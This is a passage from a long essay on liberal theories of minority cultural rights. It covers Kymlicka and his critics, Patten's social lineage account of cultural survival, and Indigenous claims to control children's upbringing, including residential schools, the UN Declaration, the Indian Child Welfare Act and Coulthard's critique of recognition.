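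The children are the hardest part of the case for Kymlicka. The trial judge found that Audrey Martinez was, for all practical purposes, culturally a Santa Claran. But internal restrictions limit a group's members, and the rule made her a non-member, so formally it did not restrict her as a member. A group could turn any restriction into a protection against outsiders in the same way, by first expelling the people it wanted to restrict. To prevent this, membership has to depend on who actually lives in the culture, whatever the group's official list says, and someone outside the group may have to decide who does.

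Kymlicka thinks that liberals can judge a minority's rule unjust without having the authority to overturn it, and he does not want a federal court to do so. Kukathas sets out Kymlicka's three reasons. National minorities are political communities with their own claim to self-government, as foreign countries are. People often experience liberal principles imposed by force as aggression or colonialism. And institutions that outsiders impose tend not to last. Kymlicka would allow intervention only against gross abuses such as slavery, and would otherwise have liberals negotiate with the group and support its own reformers. Kukathas thinks that this leaves the liberal principles with hardly any effect, since a group can treat its members as it likes as long as it stops short of enslaving or killing them.

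Kukathas goes too far, because Kymlicka's principles still guide a government when it decides which new powers to grant a group and what to pay for. But Kymlicka's comparison with foreign countries isn't wholly convincing either. Martinez was an American citizen asking a court to enforce a promise Congress had already made, that her tribe would give her equal protection.

### A culture that its members can change

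Kymlicka would protect a minority culture only if its members are free to try to change it, as Martinez wanted to change Santa Clara while continuing to live there. He distinguishes a culture's existence, which he wants to secure, from its character at any given time, which its members may alter. In *Multicultural Citizenship* he says the freedom that matters is partly the freedom "to choose which features of the culture are most worth developing". On his view, elders who fear that the young are losing their religion can ask for land, a legislature and schools in their own language, all of which might help, but not for the power to punish the young for abandoning the religion.

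Kymlicka would protect a minority culture because it gives its members a context of choice. If a minority kept its present values by silencing members who doubted them, its culture would no longer give those members that context, and Kymlicka would have no reason to protect it. He therefore cannot accept a claim to cultural survival that means preserving what members believe today, even if most of them support it.

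His argument doesn't promise a group future members either. He wants every national group to have the opportunity to maintain itself as a distinct culture, but its members may decline. In practice it is hard to tell whether young people have declined a fair opportunity or never had one, since few minorities have institutions as strong as the majority's. So someone who wants more support for a language can nearly always say that its speakers have not yet had a fair chance to keep it.

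In his later work, Kymlicka gives minorities more protection. He came to see almost every state as a nation-builder that deliberately spreads one language and one set of public institutions across its territory. He then asks why a national minority should not use the same tools, including control over the language of schooling, within the same liberal limits. If the United States may make a child learn English so that she can take part in American life, it is hard to see why Quebec may not make a child learn French.

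Kymlicka thus comes close to Taylor's conclusion without assuming that the survival of French is good in itself. On his argument, the minority may shape its children because the majority does. But this permits the minority only what the majority may rightly do, and Kymlicka admits that political theorists have not yet worked out how much that is.

### Does anyone need one particular culture?

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron attacked the first step of the argument in a 1992 article, *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative*. He agrees that options get their meaning from culture, but he denies that they must all get it from the same one. A woman in London may take her morals from the Bible, her music from Italy and her exercise from India. Each has a cultural meaning, and she can combine them without living in a single culture that contains them all. According to Duncan Ivison's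 encyclopedia article *Multiculturalism* (2015), Waldron and other cosmopolitans conclude that if liberals should promote any cultural structure, it is a diverse mixture of meanings that people are free to move around in.

Kymlicka has a good reply to part of this. The Londoner reads her Bible in English and uses English with her yoga teacher, employer and doctor. She can borrow so freely because her societal culture, in his thin sense, is so secure that she need not think about it. Waldron's argument is stronger against someone who wants to keep foreign influences out than against someone who wants a Catalan university.

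But this reply shows only that people need some societal culture, and a minority needs to show that its members need their own. A Catalan could have a wide range of options in Spanish, and a Haida child certainly has one in English. Perry (2014), in *Autonomy, Culture and Nationality in Will Kymlicka's Liberal Multiculturalism*, argues that personal autonomy requires something much less demanding than a societal culture. If so, freedom of choice alone cannot explain why a state should support Catalan when it could instead help everyone learn Spanish well.

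Kymlicka's answer rests mainly on how hard it is for people to leave their culture. It gives them a sense of secure belonging, and their self-respect is connected with the respect that others show their group. Some people move happily to another culture, but in *Multicultural Citizenship* he compares them to people who take vows of poverty, whose choice leads nobody to infer that a decent income is merely something the rest of us happen to want. On this view, it is unfair to expect a minority to bear a loss that the majority never faces.

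Like Taylor's argument about identity, this one does not cover people not yet born, because a child who grows up in Spanish has no Catalan life to leave. In 2016 Kymlicka accepted his critics' point that the claim about one's own culture needs qualification, since it might not hold for particularly small cultures or when two cultures merge slowly enough. Suppose each generation uses a little less of the old language than its parents did, and every child is at home in the mixture she grows up with. After a century or two the language is gone, though nobody was ever cut off from her own culture. The argument from freedom gives strong reasons to prevent a sudden or forced change, but hardly any to prevent this gradual loss.

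The qualification about size also matters, because the peoples most at risk of disappearing are often small. Kymlicka does not conclude that their claims are weak. He says he never meant freedom to be the only ground for minority rights, and that treaties, stolen land and colonial rule often justify the same rights more directly. That is probably the better defence of the Haida, but it differs from the argument in his first book.

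### Cultures that do not value choice

The Israeli philosophers Avishai Margalit and Moshe Halbertal think Kymlicka's argument gives too little protection. In *Liberalism and the Right to Culture* (1994) they discuss ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, whose way of life does not aim to offer its members a range of options. If cultures deserve protection because they make choice possible, as Kymlicka argues, the ultra-Orthodox have a weak claim, or perhaps a claim only to a more liberal version of their culture, which they do not want. Margalit and Halbertal think the ultra-Orthodox have a strong claim, because people have a right to the culture that gives them their identity. The appeal to identity also explains more simply why someone needs her own culture, since she cannot exchange her identity as she could exchange one set of options for another.

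Kymlicka knows that illiberal groups will be dissatisfied with what he offers. In a passage that Kukathas quotes, he concedes that critics may say his minority rights "no longer correspond to the real aims of minority groups". He replies that liberals have always meant more by tolerance than peace between groups. In the Ottoman Empire the recognized religious communities largely governed themselves, but their members had little freedom to dissent. A liberal who admires that self-government still has to object to the limits on dissent.

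Another difficulty is that the argument from identity supports letting adults live as they do, but doesn't obviously support giving them power over relatives who want to live differently. An ultra-Orthodox man who has prayed and studied in the same neighbourhood all his life would suffer badly if the state broke up his community, and this is an excellent reason for the state not to do it. But his daughter, who wants to study physics, has an identity too, and it may differ from the one he wants for her.

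In practice Kymlicka is closer to Margalit and Halbertal than he seems, because he would not force most illiberal communities to change. They disagree mainly over state support. Margalit and Halbertal think the state may have to support a culture such as ultra-Orthodoxy, while Kymlicka cannot approve of subsidies that help a group restrict its members.

Janet Halley's *Culture Constrains* makes a different objection. Defenders of cultural rights, Kymlicka among them, tend to describe how culture liberates people and leave out how it constrains them. Kymlicka can answer that he opposes internal restrictions, but these are mostly measures that a group's authorities take against members who already disagree with them. A girl who has learned since she was three that good women do not go to university may never apply, without anyone having to stop her. At eighteen she has every liberty on Kymlicka's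 list, but she learned much of her culture before she could use any of them.

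## When has a culture survived, and when has it been replaced?

Kymlicka wants to secure a culture's existence while leaving its members free to change its character, which requires some way to tell a changed culture from a lost one. Suppose a minority keeps its schools, land and newspapers, but within forty years most of its members abandon the religion their grandparents considered the heart of their way of life. If a culture consists of its core values, this one is gone, and anyone who claims that it should survive has to claim a power to prevent such changes. That power conflicts with members' freedom to revise what their parents taught them. If a culture can outlast its core values, the conflict mostly goes away, but something else has to count as losing the culture. Otherwise the minority could not say what it feared or whether a policy had helped.

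In *Rethinking Culture*, the political theorist Alan Patten (2011) thinks critics of multiculturalism have posed a serious dilemma for defenders of minority rights. Defenders can define cultures by fixed beliefs and practices, but this misdescribes real groups and threatens dissenters. If they instead admit that cultures are fluid and contested, they seem to have no grounds for saying that any particular culture is in danger. Patten tries to escape the dilemma with his social lineage account. Roughly, a culture continues as long as its members control the socialization of some successor group, whatever that group comes to believe.

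### Defining a culture by its content

Essentialism about culture is the view that each culture has certain traits, usually beliefs and practices, that all of its members share and nobody else does. The view is plausible partly because people who fear for their culture usually fear losing something definite, such as a language or a ritual, and an observer who sees an Indigenous people give up both will naturally say that it has lost its culture. The view also allows for change, since a culture can survive when its members drop inessential traits and ends when they drop essential ones.

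A culture's essential traits are hard to identify because its members disagree with one another and outsiders often agree with some of them. Even Catholicism, an obvious candidate for Quebec in 1950, doesn't fit, because some Quebecers were not believers and many millions of Catholics lived elsewhere. Patten considers a looser version, in which someone belongs to a culture if she holds enough of the beliefs on a longer list. A high threshold excludes many people who plainly belong, and a low one includes outsiders. Some list and threshold might fit one group, but the method is unlikely to work in general.

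The anthropologist Clifford Geertz suggested looking for culture in public meanings instead of private beliefs. A wink means something in a given society whatever the winker believes, and a culture might consist of many such socially established meanings. But people also disagree about what their practices mean. One villager sees a religious procession as worship, while her neighbour sees it as a display of the priest's power. If every such disagreement marks a boundary between cultures, the village has several. But if one culture can contain such disagreements, we still need a reason not to say that the whole world has a single culture.

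Essentialism also makes reform look like destruction. If the obedience of wives is one of a group's essential values, the group ceases to exist when it gives that value up, so a woman who campaigns against it is by definition attacking her own people's survival. A liberal defender of minority rights can't accept that conclusion, though conservative elders might welcome it.

### Quebec's Quiet Revolution

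Kymlicka's favourite example against essentialism is Quebec's Quiet Revolution, the province's rapid secularization and modernization around the 1960s. Before 1960, the Catholic Church was the leading force in French-Canadian nationalism. Within a few years, it had lost much of its authority to the provincial government, and Quebecers had revised many of their values and institutions. Yet few people would say that one culture ended in Quebec and another replaced it. In his first book, Kymlicka says the culture's "structure" survived while its "character" changed.

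Kymlicka says little about how to recognize a structure, and he concedes that defining cultural communities is a "vexed problem". *Liberalism and the Problem of Cultural Membership* (1991), a critical study of his book, suggests that the Quiet Revolution broke up the community that he thinks survived it. French-speakers in Quebec, Ontario and Manitoba had plausibly belonged to one Catholic, French-speaking nation. Once the province of Quebec took over the Church's leading role, membership in the nation came close to requiring residence there, and French-speakers in the other two provinces had to reassert separate identities as Franco-Ontarians or Franco-Manitobans. It is therefore unclear how far today's French-speakers belong to the same community as the French-Canadians of 1950.

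Kymlicka hints at where to draw the line. He thinks it proper for a culture's character to change through its members' choices, but not for outsiders' choices to put its survival at risk. One could therefore say that a culture continues through the changes its members choose and ends when outsiders impose change on it. This definition would appeal to liberals because it ties survival to freedom, but Patten rejects it because members can also end their culture by their own choices.

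### Misael's move to Boca Manu

His example, taken from an essay by the ecologist John Terborgh, is Misael, a member of the Machiguenga, an Indigenous people of the Peruvian Amazon. Misael was famous in his remote village for his skill with a bow. He moved his family to Boca Manu, a river port with a mixed population, where his archery is of no use and he does menial work as a second-class citizen. He moved so that his children could go to a better school than the one in the village, which missionaries ran badly. The children will soon speak Spanish and live like their neighbours in town. If enough families make the same choice, Machiguenga culture will be gone in a generation or two.

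Terborgh does not describe poverty or oppression driving Misael away. Patten points out that even if Misael had little real choice, a comfortable member of another minority could also leave for even better opportunities. If many did so, their culture would disappear although everyone had chosen freely.

Terborgh thinks the culture is being lost because the children will not have their father's skills or think as Machiguenga do. His critics Yu and Shepard replied that he was treating culture as static, when the Machiguenga had been changing all along in their dealings with the Incas, the Spanish, missionaries, and rubber and oil companies. Terborgh answered that those changes were incremental, while this one is fundamental. But fundamental change cannot be the whole explanation, because Quebec also changed fundamentally and its culture survived. Patten agrees with Terborgh that Machiguenga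 culture is being lost, but he thinks the reason is that other people are taking over the job of forming Machiguenga children.

### Control over socialization

Patten uses "socialization" to mean all the processes that shape people's beliefs and values, including family life, school, work, government, the media, popular culture and the language people speak. Together these make up a formative context, and people share a culture to the extent that they have grown up in the same formative context and outsiders have not. Members of a culture needn't have had identical upbringings or agree with one another. Siblings often react to the same parents in opposite ways, and a generation may embrace, mock or reject what its elders taught it while still belonging to their culture.

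A culture continues to the extent that its members control how a successor group is socialized, which may include immigrants as well as children. It ends when no such group exists. Misael's children still have their parents, but most of their teachers, classmates and future employers will not be Machiguenga. In Quebec, by contrast, francophone Quebecers raised the generation that made the Quiet Revolution, and that generation raised the next.

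For Patten, losing control over how any new generation is formed is itself the loss of the Machiguenga's culture, rather than a cause of it, just as getting married is itself how a man stops being a bachelor. If loss of control were only a cause, something else would have to have disappeared, and we would be back to looking for essential traits. Most biologists no longer define a species by traits that all its members share, but treat it as a lineage that has bred in isolation from others. Patten similarly treats a culture as a lineage of people who have brought one another up.

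People who want to revive a culture usually try to get control of schools, media and territory, but this is weak evidence for his claim, since a group that cared only about keeping certain traits would want the schools too. Quebec is better evidence, because most of the traits changed there while the same group stayed in control.

A culture, like a lineage, can have several successors. By 1800 the cultures of France and French Canada were clearly distinct, yet both continued the French culture of 1600. The Québécois and the Franco-Ontarians could likewise both continue the French Canada of 1950, though Franco-Ontarians have much less control over the world their children grow up in.

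Patten's definition of control needs revising. He counts a group as controlling an institution if its members hold most of the positions of authority there, or if most of the other participants have already had some upbringing in the group. Read literally, this implies that an Indigenous nation would control a residential school whose pupils all came from that nation, even if the staff wanted to turn them into English-speakers. Patten can't intend this, because he describes taking children from their communities into such schools as a "blatant and brutal" effort to extinguish a culture. Who is in the classroom matters, since children learn a great deal from each other, but authority has to count for more.

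Another objection is that Patten's definition produces too many cultures, perhaps one for every county and family, or separate ones for men and women. He replies that families mostly pass on what the wider society is already discussing, and that men and women largely go through the same institutions, though these treat them differently. He also requires the shared upbringing to have a large enough effect to matter morally. He accepts that this makes the number of cultures depend partly on our reasons for asking. Two people could agree on every fact about the schools and newspapers of a Welsh valley and still disagree about whether it has its own culture.

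### Three groups and two verdicts

Patten (2013) argues in *Cultural Preservation and Liberal Values* that his account gives better answers than essentialism does about groups that have changed a great deal.

| Group | What changed | Verdict if core traits define a culture | Verdict on the social lineage account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec | Dominant values and practices, including the authority of the Church | Lost, if Catholicism was part of the core | Survived, because francophone Quebecers brought up the next generation |
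| The Irish | Most people switched to English | Lost, if the language was part of the core | Survived in part |
| The Pueblo | Loss of ancestral languages | Lost, if the language was part of the core | Survived where the Pueblo still socialize their own young |

An essentialist could avoid the wrong verdict on Quebec by saying that its core was the French language all along. But if language is the core of a culture, the Irish lost their culture when most of them switched to English. She could say that the core was language in Quebec and something else in Ireland, but then she seems to be choosing the core after seeing what lasted.

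Patten calls the Irish only a partial case of a culture surviving without its old language. That seems right, because a people that changes its language also starts reading newspapers and books by outsiders, and so loses some control over what shapes its children. The Pueblo are a weaker example than he suggests, because they are several nations and not all of them had lost their language when Julia Martinez was raising her children at Santa Clara.

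People can also keep an identity without a culture. Patten cites Kwame Anthony Appiah's view that Americans increasingly identify with ethnic groups that barely exist any longer as distinct cultures, since the children of immigrants go through the same schools and watch the same television as everyone else. On the social lineage account, a people has not survived as a culture if its grandchildren proudly claim its identity but grow up entirely in another people's institutions. Some groups would disagree and say that the identity is what they care about.

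### Is the account circular?

The political scientist William James Booth (2013), in *Maîtres Chez Nous*, argues that Patten has not escaped essentialism. To tell whether a culture's members control its schools, we have to know who the members are, which seems to require a description of the culture. Booth illustrates the point with Gabriel Conroy in James Joyce's story "The Dead", who casually dismisses the idea of learning Irish. His remark is jarring because other people think the language is already his. Nobody would mind if a Norwegian visitor said the same. Booth concludes that socialization presupposes an "us" to whom the culture already belongs.

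Patten replies that such feelings affect who gets taught, and so how likely a culture is to continue, but do not determine who becomes a member. When a Somali family moves to the United States, the children go to American schools, learn English and watch American television. They become culturally American even though nobody thought of them as American before.

This deals with newcomers, but we also have to identify the people who socialize them. Patten can answer that a culture begins when some people undergo an influential upbringing that outsiders do not, and that its later members are those whom earlier members socialized. This is no more circular than a family tree, which has to start with somebody but doesn't require a trait that all the descendants share. Booth's objection therefore fails, though in practice it may be very hard to say when the upbringing became distinct enough to begin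 a culture.

### An authoritarian elite

Booth also doubts that continuity, as Patten defines it, has any value. If an authoritarian elite runs the schools and the media and raises each generation to obey it, the culture continues because the elite controls socialization, but it is hard to see why a liberal should be glad of that.

Patten largely accepts the example and says that his account explains what preserving a culture is, not when people ought to preserve one. He thinks people often have good reasons to want their culture preserved. They may face discrimination in the majority's culture, find that it lacks practices they value, or simply be attached to the culture that shaped them. But he denies that liberal principles include any general right to cultural preservation. In his view, people are owed a fair opportunity to pursue their commitments, so the state should treat their languages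 and traditions even-handedly. If preserving a culture would deny that opportunity to vulnerable members, the argument for preserving it does not apply.

He still sees some value in the continuity of an illiberal culture, because its members may reasonably love its language, cuisine, everyday customs and the internal opposition it usually has. He thinks a liberal state should reform the illiberal parts without absorbing the people into the majority.

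This is a reasonable answer on value, but the example also shows a problem with the word "control". Suppose a few hundred officials decide what every child learns, and most parents hate it. The officials and parents belong to the same culture, so by Patten's definition its members control the socialization of the young, although nearly all of them have no say. He requires only that insiders do the shaping, but people who read that a culture's members control their children's upbringing will imagine parents and elected school boards. The definition does have an attractive implication for reform, because moving power over the schools from officials to parents would not count as any loss of the culture, whereas a takeover by outsiders would, to that extent.

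Phillips (2017), in *What Makes Culture Special?*, raises a related objection. She agrees that groups transmit culture through power, and so finds it odd that a group's past power over its members should help qualify it for rights. She describes a miner's son who goes to university and can no longer talk easily to his parents, and they can't pass on their way of seeing the world to his children. The family has suffered a cultural loss, but hardly anyone would want the state to reverse the decline of its class culture. The same goes for immigrant parents whose children no longer accept arranged marriage.

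Phillips admits that Patten does not defend rights whenever a culture declines, so her examples do little to undermine his definition of loss. But they show that the definition cannot explain why Misael's loss deserves more public concern than the miner's. Patten relies on fair opportunity, and argues that some commitments matter more than others to people's lives. Phillips thinks the difference lies in a history of dispossession, discrimination or subordination that still produces inequality. Her explanation fits the Machiguenga better, but it would give less support to a minority that was simply small and had never suffered much injustice.

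### Conquest and the broken chain

Booth's remaining objection is about peoples whom a larger state absorbed by force. British troops defeated the French on the Plains of Abraham, outside Quebec City, in 1759. If conquest took from the French settlers control over their social reproduction, their culture ended under Patten's test, and today's Québécois cannot claim rights as the people who were conquered.

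Patten answers that government is only one of the institutions through which people shape the next generation. A conqueror may control the forts and courts while families, parishes and villages carry on much as before, and the British made no wholehearted attempt to turn French Canadians into English-speakers. He adds that Kymlicka's argument doesn't require cultural continuity since 1759, because a national minority only has to show that, unlike immigrants, it never gave up its rights by choice.

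He is right about Quebec, but the reply works less well for peoples whose conquerors did more to destroy their culture. Canada's residential schools did far more damage to the transmission of culture among the Haida than the British conquest did among the French. If a group's claims depended on continuity, a state could weaken those claims by disrupting the culture more brutally. Patten allows that a culture may seem to die and then revive when people who still identify with it learn from its remaining members or, if there are none, from its texts and recordings. That explains how a people can resume passing on its culture, but not why anyone owes it help. A claim to help also needs Phillips's appeal to past injustice or Kymlicka's point that the people never gave up its rights.

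### Who does the shaping

If Patten is right, a claim to cultural survival protects the people who shape future members, but not the values that result. A devout woman in Quebec in 1955 might have wanted above all for her grandchildren to be Catholic. Most of what she hoped for did not happen, yet on Patten's account her culture survived. He admits that survival in his sense only makes the traits people may love in their culture more likely to last, and doesn't guarantee any of them. Misael, for example, would have had a better chance of finding Machiguenga rituals in his village than in Boca Manu.

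A group can therefore ask, in the name of survival, for whatever affects who brings up the young, such as its own broadcasting or a say over who settles on its territory. Like Kymlicka's argument, the account gives elders no ground for punishing young people who lose their faith, but its reason is that the culture will continue if those young people raise the next generation themselves. Even control over schools leaves open what they should teach. In *Equal Recognition*, Patten (2015) replies to other critics with a similar point about self-determination, which settles who decides but not the standards they should use.

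However, control and values are not completely separate, because some values keep people inside the institutions that form the next generation. If young Amish stop believing that they should live apart from the world, many will move to town, and their children will grow up much as Misael's do. Patten accepts that a strong sense of belonging makes a culture more likely to continue, so an Amish elder could adopt his definition and still argue that survival depends on teaching this belief. For a group like the Amish, a claim to control children's upbringing comes close to a claim about what they should value.

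## On what grounds do Indigenous peoples claim control over how their children are raised?

Patten's account of cultural loss does not explain why a people is entitled to bring up its own children. Indigenous peoples have long had their own answers. In 1970 parents in Alberta occupied the Blue Quills residential school for more than two weeks and won the right to run it themselves. Two years later the National Indian Brotherhood, which then represented First Nations across Canada, published the policy paper *Indian Control of Indian Education*. The Brotherhood demanded that parents and local communities, instead of federal officials, decide what First Nations children learned. It wanted schools to teach them their own history and languages and prepare them to earn a living in Canada.

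Indigenous peoples claim this control on four grounds, which they often combine. One is self-government. Indigenous nations ran their own affairs, including the raising of children, before Canada or the United States existed, and many never agreed to stop. Another is repair for the harm those states did by taking children away to assimilate them. Many also cite duties to their ancestors, descendants and land, which a people can't fulfil unless its young learn them. Some want protection from a state that still dominates them. These grounds support different powers, and some would hold even if no government had ever wronged anyone.

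### Schools that took children from their families

The claim to repair rests on a history that official inquiries have documented at length. Canada's residential schools, which churches mostly ran and the federal government paid for, took in 150,000 First Nations, Métis and Inuit children over more than a century, according to *Canada's residential schools a history of 'institutionalized child neglect'*, a news report on the inquiry. The inquiry, the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada, heard from more than 6,000 witnesses, most of them former students. Its report, *Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future*, concluded that Canada separated children from their parents "primarily to break their link to their culture and identity". The commissioners called this cultural genocide, meaning the destruction of the structures and practices that let a group continue as a group. They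 thought the government wanted to escape its legal and financial obligations to Aboriginal peoples and gain control of their land. The national register of children who died now has more than 4,000 names.

The United States had a similar system. It was modeled on the Carlisle school in Pennsylvania, which opened in 1879 under Richard Henry Pratt, who wanted to "Kill the Indian in him, and save the man". The Interior Department's *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Investigative Report* (Newland, 2024) lists 417 federal schools in 37 states or territories, and another 1,025 institutions that served similar aims. At least 973 children died at the federal schools. The inquiry identified 18,624 pupils by name, but there were certainly many more. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Federal Investigation Finds At Least 973 Children Died* cites a Native coalition's estimate that over 80% of Indigenous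 school-age children were in federal or church boarding schools by 1926.

Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurring opinion in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), a U.S. Supreme Court case about the adoption of Indian children, describes how officials filled these schools. (American law still uses the word "Indian".) In 1893 Congress allowed officials to withhold food rations from families who would not give up their children, and some officials seized children. The schools gave children English names, cut their hair and often forbade them to speak their own languages. At times as much as 95% of the schools' funding came from the government's sale of Indian land.

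When the schools began to close, state welfare agencies took children instead. Surveys in 1969 and 1974 suggested that 25% to 35% of Indian children were living apart from their families. In one report, only about 1% of removals involved alleged physical abuse, and social workers gave vague grounds such as "neglect" for most of the others. These figures come from an advocacy group, the Association on American Indian Affairs, but Congress also found the numbers alarmingly high.

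If governments took away a people's control over how its children are raised, returning that control repairs the harm more directly than money does. Some of the loss would probably have happened anyway, as a government might object, since languages have often disappeared without residential schools. But nobody can say how much, and it is hard to see why the peoples who lost their children should bear the uncertainty. A more serious limit is that the governments and churches that did the damage could in principle finish repairing it. If a nation based its authority over schooling on repair alone, it would have to accept that it might lose that authority once it had recovered.

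### Articles 8, 13 and 14 of the UN Declaration

The United Nations General Assembly (2007) adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples after a long drafting process that included Indigenous representatives. Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand voted against it and later changed their positions. The Declaration does not bind states as a treaty would.

Under Article 8, Indigenous peoples have the right "not to be subjected to forced assimilation or destruction of their culture". States must prevent, and provide redress for, any action whose "aim or effect" is to take away a people's values or its existence as a separate people. The word "effect" extends this duty to a government that teaches every child in the majority's language for convenience, with no wish to assimilate anyone. A sensible reading probably requires some coercion, or at least a policy that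 the state could have avoided. Read literally, the article would also cover television that the young happen to prefer, which the drafters can hardly have meant.

Under Article 13 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, peoples may "revitalize, use, develop and transmit to future generations" their histories, languages, oral traditions and philosophies, and states must take effective measures to protect this right. The right to revitalize a language helps a people like the Haida, whose language most families no longer pass on. But the right to transmit a language is a right to teach it and does not guarantee that anyone will go on speaking it, so the article comes closer to a claim to fair support than to a claim to future members.

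Under Article 14 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, Indigenous peoples may "establish and control their educational systems and institutions" in their own languages and by their own methods. The article also gives Indigenous individuals, particularly children, a right to all levels and forms of state education without discrimination. States must help children who live away from their communities get an education in their own culture and language when possible. A nation may therefore run its own school and a child may attend a state school, but the article does not specify who chooses if the child's parents and nation disagree. The preamble mentions the "shared responsibility" of families and communities for bringing up children, consistent with the rights of the child, and Article 46 requires respect for everyone's human rights.

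All four grounds appear in the Declaration. Articles 3 and 4 recognize self-determination and self-government, and Article 8 provides for redress. Article 25 refers to peoples' responsibilities to future generations for their land, and Article 7 forbids the forcible removal of children to another group. So governments and Indigenous peoples could agree on the text while disagreeing about why the rights exist.

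### The Indian Child Welfare Act

In 1978 Calvin Isaac, chief of the Mississippi Band of Choctaw Indians, told the US Congress that his people's cultural survival was at risk if outsiders raised their children, whom he called "the only real means for the transmission of the tribal heritage". Congress passed the Indian Child Welfare Act the same year. It covers children who belong to a tribe, and children who are eligible to join and have a biological parent who is a member.

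If such a child lives on a reservation, only the tribe's own court may decide a custody case. Elsewhere a state court usually decides, but in cases of involuntary removal the tribe must receive notice and may take part. Anyone who wants to remove a child from her parents must first make active efforts to keep the family together, and must prove by clear and convincing evidence that she is likely to suffer serious harm if she stays. Ending the parents' rights altogether requires proof of such harm beyond a reasonable doubt. If the child needs adoptive parents, the court must prefer her relatives, then other members of her tribe, then other Indian families, unless it finds good cause to do otherwise.

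The Indian Child Welfare Act limits parents as well as officials. In the 1980s, a Choctaw couple who lived on the reservation arranged for their twins to be born some 200 miles away and agreed to their adoption by a non-Indian family. The Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that the twins' legal home was still the reservation, so the decision belonged to the tribal court. That court then let the adoptive mother keep them, which suggests that the tribe cared about more than its numbers.

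### What *Brackeen* decided and what it left open

Chad and Jennifer Brackeen, a non-Indian couple in Texas, fostered A.L.M., a boy with a Navajo mother and a Cherokee father, from the age of ten months. Both parents and a grandmother wanted the Brackeens to adopt him, but the two nations objected, and the Navajo Nation found a Navajo family in New Mexico who were not related to him. A Texas court refused the adoption. The Brackeens challenged the Indian Child Welfare Act in federal court, the Navajo family withdrew, and the adoption went ahead. The couple also wanted to adopt his sister, and they continued their challenge alongside other families and the state of Texas.

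The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the challenge by seven votes to two. The majority held that Congress has the power to make rules for the custody of Indian children. It also held that the Act does not unlawfully force state governments to carry out federal policy, since Congress may require state courts to apply federal law. The Court did not decide whether the Act discriminates by race, because the families had sued federal officials, and a ruling against those officials would not have bound the state courts and agencies that place children.

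Tribes welcomed the result, but the majority's reasoning gives Indigenous self-government less support than the result suggests. The majority relied on Congress's "plenary and exclusive" power over Indian tribes, and quoted the Court's statement in Julia Martinez's case that Congress may even eliminate a tribe's powers of self-government. On that view, the Act stands because Congress wanted it, and a later Congress could repeal it. Gorsuch argued instead that tribes are independent sovereigns with exclusive power over their internal affairs, and that Congress's power is robust but not plenary. No other justice joined that part of his opinion. Similarly, in 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a federal law that affirms Indigenous peoples' authority over child welfare, without deciding whether the constitution protects that authority.

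It remains unsettled whether treating Indian children differently in placement decisions is racial discrimination. Justice Brett Kavanaugh (2023) joined the majority in *Haaland v. Brackeen* but called the issue "serious", because a court might deny a child a placement on account of race even when it would otherwise be in her best interests. Tribes reply that being Indian in law is a matter of political membership. They rely on *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for Indians. *Federal Indian Law as Method*, a law review essay, takes the test from that case to be whether special treatment is rationally connected to Congress's unique obligation toward Indians.

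The tribes' reply works well for the preference given to the child's own tribe, since governments commonly have a special interest in their own citizens. It works less well for the preference given to "other Indian families", which would place a Navajo child with a Seminole family before an unrelated white one, even though she is not a Seminole citizen. The lower court's judges split evenly on this preference. A better argument for it is that it helps repair a past harm. Officials took children because they were Indian, whichever nation they came from, so a remedy could reasonably use the same category. It is doubtful that today's justices would accept this argument.

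In October 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear *N.R. v. Ellison*, a challenge to the Indian Child Welfare Act. Two foster parents had cared for Red Lake twins with severe disabilities for more than a year before the county moved them to a relative. The Goldwater Institute (2026), a conservative legal organization that represents the couple, argued in its petition that the Act protects Indian children less than others. The Minnesota Supreme Court had ruled in March that the couple had no standing to raise this argument. In *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to Indian Child Welfare Act*, Pieklo (2026) stresses that the mother, the Red Lake Nation, the state, the county and the twins' guardian in the case all wanted the twins to live with their grandmother. Pieklo writes for the Native American Rights Fund, which represented the mother. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case is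 not a ruling on the merits, so the question remains open and another couple could bring the same argument next year.

### Coulthard's case against recognition

Glen Coulthard, a Yellowknives Dene political theorist, thinks Indigenous peoples should expect little from rights a state grants them. His *Red Skin, White Masks* (2014) is partly a reply to Taylor, who holds that people need others to recognize who they are. Taylor draws on Hegel's story of a master who depends on his slave for recognition but can't get it from someone he treats as a thing. Coulthard follows Frantz Fanon, the Martinican psychiatrist and theorist of colonialism, who answered that a colonial master wants the slave's work, not his recognition. Coulthard argues that Canada mostly wants land, so it can celebrate Indigenous cultures, fund their languages and sign self-government agreements while keeping the land and the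 final say, and nothing in the relationship pushes it toward equality.

Coulthard also worries that people come to want what the state is willing to give. In the 1970s, Dene who opposed a pipeline through the Mackenzie Valley spoke of belonging to the land and having obligations to it. He thinks decades of negotiating land claims have encouraged Dene leaders to speak of the land as property, and of justice as a share of the revenue. He is also suspicious of official reconciliation, because an apology for the residential schools can suggest that colonialism is over, whereas he thinks it continues as long as the state holds the land it took.

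Foster care also supports his point about the present. In Canada's 2021 census, Indigenous children were 7.7% of children under fifteen but 53.8% of those in foster care. Poverty as well as prejudice may explain the gap, but either way, a mother whose child is in care has lost control of the child's upbringing, and for her the wrong that needs correcting is happening now.

Coulthard's objection is strong where recognition depends on the state's goodwill, as it does under the Indian Child Welfare Act. It is weaker as practical advice, because a grandmother at Red Lake needed that Act this year, however poor its foundations. Coulthard accepts some of this. He asks Indigenous peoples to stop relying on courts and negotiations as the main way to freedom, but not to abandon them. He wants them to put more effort into practices such as hunting, harvesting and governing on their own territory, from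 which he thinks people learn how to treat one another and the land. He has taught this way at the Dechinta Centre in the Northwest Territories, where students learn from Dene elders in the bush.

Other Indigenous authors reject the assumption from which the liberal argument starts. Dale Turner, an Anishinaabe philosopher, argues in *This Is Not a Peace Pipe* (2006) that Kymlicka takes Canada's sovereignty over Indigenous peoples for granted and then asks what rights they should have within it. In the story of the two shipwrecked groups, Dworkin's island is empty when the ships arrive, so the only problem is how the newcomers should share it. Turner asks how the newcomers came to be in charge of people who already lived there. Kymlicka does treat stolen land and broken treaties as reasons for minority rights, but Turner wants Indigenous nations to be equal parties to the discussion of what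 Canada is, and minority rights granted by Canada do not achieve that.

### Duties to ancestors, descendants and land

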